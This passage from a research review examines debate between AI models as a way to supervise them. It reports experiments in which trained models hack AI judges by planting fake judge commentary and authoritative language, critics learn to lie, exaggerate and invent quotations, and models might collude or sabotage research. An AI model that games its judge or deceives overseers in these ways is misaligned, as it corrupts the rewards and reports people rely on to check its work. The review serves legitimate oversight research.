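Before the training, the judge accepted 96% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.4. Afterwards it still accepted about 96% of right answers, but also 91% of wrong ones, and d′ fell to about 0.5. Acceptance of wrong answers also rose when Zhou froze the judge in its original state, so the answers themselves had become more deceptive. A d′ describes a judge facing a particular set of arguments, and the same judge can do much worse with a different set. This seriously limits what the courtroom research can predict, because the speakers in those experiments had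 never practised against the people judging them.

The wrong answers also fooled judges that had played no part in the training. A panel of models from three companies accepted 55% of the wrong answers, up from 44% before the training, even though all three models had to approve an answer. Zhou found that a much better defence was to have the judge commit to its own answer before assessing the model's. The judge then accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was only told to work the problem out again. But debate is supposed to help with problems that the judge can't solve, and this defence doesn't work on those.

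Some judges resist exploitation better than others when models are trained against them. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models against fixed AI judges in 12 model-judge combinations, also on school mathematics. The table gives the results for one model, which began with 33% accuracy, and three judges from the same family. The second column is the chance that the judge initially rated a random right answer above a random wrong one.

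| Judge's size (parameters) | Right answer rated higher at the start | Wrong answers accepted, before → late in training | Model's final accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 74% | 45% → 99% | 9% |
| 3 billion | 84% | 27% → 86% | 25% |
| 7 billion | 89% | 16% → 47% | 33% |

The two larger judges were nearly equal at the start, but the 3-billion-parameter judge ended up accepting almost twice as many wrong answers. When Wang instead rewarded the same model for answers that were actually correct, its accuracy finished at 32%, so the large falls in accuracy came from the judges' mistakes. Across all 12 combinations, judges with better initial discrimination tended to be fooled less (correlation −0.69). Twelve combinations are too few to rule out that the ability gap between model and judge also mattered. Still, the result is a reason to choose judges carefully, even if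 training eventually exposes some of their weaknesses.

### Adding a critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether an opponent prevents this. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the rewards. Kenton also led the 2024 study that compared debate and consultancy on nine tasks.) They trained a model on competition mathematics in three ways:

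- *Judge only:* the model writes a solution, and a weaker AI judge decides whether the final answer is correct.
- *Debate:* a second copy of the model, the critic, argues against the solution before the judge decides.
- *True answers:* software checks the final answer, with no judge involved.

Kenton and colleagues trained one model, of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, both to write solutions as the solver and to act as the critic. The critic had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself and stayed unchanged during training. It voted eight times on each solution. If six votes accepted the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. In the versions with a judge, the researchers used the true answers only for measurement.

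When the solver trained with only the judge, its reward kept rising, but its accuracy soon peaked and then fell. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth also fell. The solver relied increasingly on authoritative language and on commentary presented as the judge's or the critic's words. By 60% of the way through training, such commentary appeared in almost every solution. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

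With a critic, the judge's verdicts remained informative for much longer, and accuracy levelled off instead of falling.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge only | 72.6% | Fell |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% | Stayed near the peak |
| True answers | 77.3% | Levelled off |

Debate recovered about 45% of the difference between the judge's rewards and perfect ones ((74.7 − 72.6)/(77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45). The plateau matters more than the two extra points because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that still works if they train for too long.

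Part of this stability may come from slower training. Kenton and colleagues used a learning rate four times lower for debate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. A solver that changes more slowly will take longer to learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Slower training can't easily explain the higher peak, but a comparison at equal learning rates would strengthen the case for debate. The experiment also included only three runs with the judge alone and four with a critic.

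The critic mattered more when the judge was weaker. Kenton and colleagues switched off the judge's private reasoning and limited its responses to fewer than 50 words, so it could hardly solve problems for itself. The solver hacked this weaker judge faster. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver answer the critic helped further, bringing accuracy nearly to the level reached with the normal judge and a critic.

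The rebuttal had no such benefit with the normal judge. Elasky and colleagues had also found that rebuttals barely changed verdicts, but they hadn't trained their debaters and cautioned that rebuttals might still help in training. The experiment with the weakened judge supports that caution.

Kenton and colleagues also tried showing the judge two solutions and rewarding the one it preferred. By the earlier formula for choosing between two speakers, a comparison should make the judge more accurate, but the formula assumes a fixed d′, and training changes d′. The solver hacked this judge faster than it hacked a judge that saw a single solution. Neither solution included criticism of the other, so a solution could win just by being more appealing.

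### What the critic learns to do

Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that debate limits exploitation in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post with the same title as the paper. They suspect that strong training against any fixed judge, however intelligent, will find flaws in the judge unless something counteracts this. The critic gets more reward whenever it exposes a trick, so tricks should stop being rewarded. After training, developers would keep only the solver's first answer from the debate, so they don't mind if the critic lies, provided that the solver learns to give correct answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a case as hard as possible, whatever the truth.

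The critic lied even though its default instructions told it to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often conceded, but by the end it rarely did, and it behaved the same way as a critic instructed to attack. It exaggerated small ambiguities and wrote in bold and capitals, and with the weakened judge it also made up quotations. Rewards could also override bad instructions. When Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers, it learned through training to ignore the instruction and solve the problems. A courtroom oath also instructs witnesses to be honest, but courts can punish witnesses who lie.

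In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate and accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless designers restrict the debaters. Their word limit worked, but it leaves the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake.

The solver can still improve when the critic is dishonest. If the critic's attacks lower the judge's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers by the same number of percentage points, the solver gains as much as before by being right. A general warning to the judge can leave a model's incentive to be right unchanged for the same reason. But if the critic persuades the judge to reject every answer, the solver is never rewarded and has no incentive to be right.

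A parallel experiment by Wells and colleagues, which Kenton and colleagues discuss, fits this explanation. The solver's accuracy on mathematics problems rose even though the critic learned to deceive the judge with spurious objections and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The problems were easier than those Kenton and colleagues used, and the model could already solve most of them, which may have helped it keep improving despite unreliable verdicts.

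An honest critic may also struggle to convince the judge, even when it knows the right answer. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to train critics. A critic trained only to classify solutions as right or wrong learned to do so fairly well, but one trained to lead the judge to the correct verdict improved only slowly. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its verdicts too noisy to learn from.

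Debate also requires both copies to try to win. Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that already misaligned models could collude to fool the judge, so they propose starting debate training before the models become that misaligned.

### Does the critic have to keep learning?

A critic that never improves would be cheaper and might be easier to control. In the search example, a fixed critic that exposed 90% of deceptive arguments would cut the share of them that work from 1% to 0.1%. A debater would then need about ten times as many tries for the same chance of success. A critic that learns, by contrast, can respond to the arguments that got past it.

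The research team Arcadia Alignment tested this without training any models. The team had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then selected the ones that did best with a weaker judge. Selecting the solutions that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy on a set of programming problems. Adding a critic removed this effect, but selecting the most damaging critiques did not measurably change accuracy.

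Kenton and colleagues' preliminary experiments suggest the opposite, since critics that weren't trained alongside the solver did no better than no critic at all. Both results may be right. Picking the best of ten or twenty solutions applies mild pressure compared with a full training run, and it can't teach a model a trick it can reuse on other problems. Arcadia Alignment's main experiment also used only 28 problems, too few to rule out a small benefit from better critiques.

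Tricks that carry over between problems are a particular danger in training. Kenton and colleagues found that rewards earned from the AI judge carried over to new problems better than rewards for true answers did. They suggest that a judge's weakness may be similar across problems, whereas each problem needs its own mathematics. Training on even a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could therefore change the model's behaviour on many others. A jury's weakness does less harm because the next case usually has different lawyers and jurors.

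### Restraint without refutation

An opponent may change what debaters learn even if its arguments have little effect on the verdict. The first clear evidence came from *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, which used small, now outdated models. The debaters could read a short story that the judge couldn't. Training them to win raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, while training consultants to persuade the same judge didn't improve it.

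The judge also read arguments from pairs of opposing consultants who had never seen each other's. Comparing these pairs with debates separates the value of rebuttal from the value of hearing a second speaker.

| What the judge read | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two opposing consultants | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

If the judge was unbiased, the earlier formula predicts that adding a second speaker raises accuracy from 68% to 75%, and it did. Rebuttal could account for at most the last two percentage points. The judge was just as accurate in debates with only opening statements as in those with replies.

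Training affected debaters and consultants very differently. After training, debaters quoted almost twice as much from the story, while consultants seemed to quote less and repeated themselves more. The debaters that won most often with the trained judge also won most often with a different, untrained one (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests they had learned tricks that worked mainly on one judge. An assertion without a quotation probably looks weaker beside an opponent's quotation, even if the opponent never mentions the assertion.

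In 2026 researchers found a similar pattern in a picture-guessing task adapted from Irving and colleagues' original paper. The judge, a simple image classifier, has to identify a picture from four of its 36 squares. It was trained on randomly chosen squares and then kept fixed. In consultancy, one program names what the picture shows and chooses all four squares. In debate, an opponent chooses two of them.

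As the consultant selected squares more aggressively to convince this judge, the accuracy of its answers fell by 3 to 23 percentage points, depending on the set of pictures. In debate, accuracy stayed roughly level. But debate was at best less than three points more accurate than averaging the judge's verdicts over all 58,905 ways of choosing four squares, which requires no debate. When the researchers retrained the judge on the squares that each format produced, debate had no meaningful advantage over consultancy.

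So in this task, the opponent mainly kept the other program away from rare, misleading selections. Averaging is a strong alternative with pictures because random squares usually contain some useful information. Random lines from a novel would seldom answer a question about its plot, so debate may add more there. The programs also couldn't explain anything to the judge, which is a debater's main job.

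### How much error is tolerable

Debate doesn't need a perfect judge if people use the trained system where occasional mistakes are harmless. In 2025 Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case on this basis. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs is for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. It rests on four claims:

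1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
2. Being good at the game means that the agent is mostly honest.
3. The agent won't become much less honest while people are using it.
4. The setting can tolerate some errors.

Human judgement matters most for the second claim. If people's mistakes are predictable, an agent can become good at the game by exploiting them, so its success isn't evidence of honesty. The fourth claim allows for some error, but how much depends on where the errors occur.

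Suppose that 1% of an agent's results are false, and that sabotaging a project would take ten false results in a row. If the false results occur at random, the chance that any particular ten are all false is 0.01¹⁰, or one in 100 billion billion. But if they all concern one subject that the judges misunderstand, a project on that subject could receive only false results while the agent's overall error rate stayed at 1%. The safety case can therefore hold at a much higher error rate when errors are scattered than when they are concentrated. Most jury and debate experiments report average accuracy, which doesn't show whether errors are scattered or concentrated.

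### Would people be as easy to hack?

All the training results in this section come from debates with AI judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested human judges, but its debaters had never trained on anyone's verdicts. The same is true of the models in Liu and colleagues' debates, which used manipulative rhetoric because the researchers told them to. Wen and colleagues found that training on human ratings can teach models to mislead the raters, but those models had no opponent. Researchers have largely not tested whether an opponent would protect human judges from being misled by models trained this way.

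People would probably resist some of the tricks that worked on AI judges. For example, a person is unlikely to mistake a debater's commentary for their own verdict. People may be less resistant to long, emphatic arguments, since verbosity had the largest estimated effect on Liu and colleagues' human judges, though that estimate was very uncertain.

Debaters might also never face human judges during training, since developers would probably use an AI judge that imitates people, as the researchers did in the 2024 experiment with hidden stories. Debaters would then learn to exploit the AI judge's weaknesses, some shared with people and others caused by imperfect imitation. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect people mainly to design the rules and audit the results, so people would at least have a chance to notice a trick and change the protocol.

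Researchers could test how far the tricks carry over to people without training debaters on human verdicts. They could save copies of the debaters at several stages of training against an AI judge, then have people judge debates from each stage. If people's d′ fell over the course of training, the debaters would have learned something that works on humans too. About 260 verdicts from each of two stages would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 84% to 74%. That many verdicts is well within the size of existing human studies.
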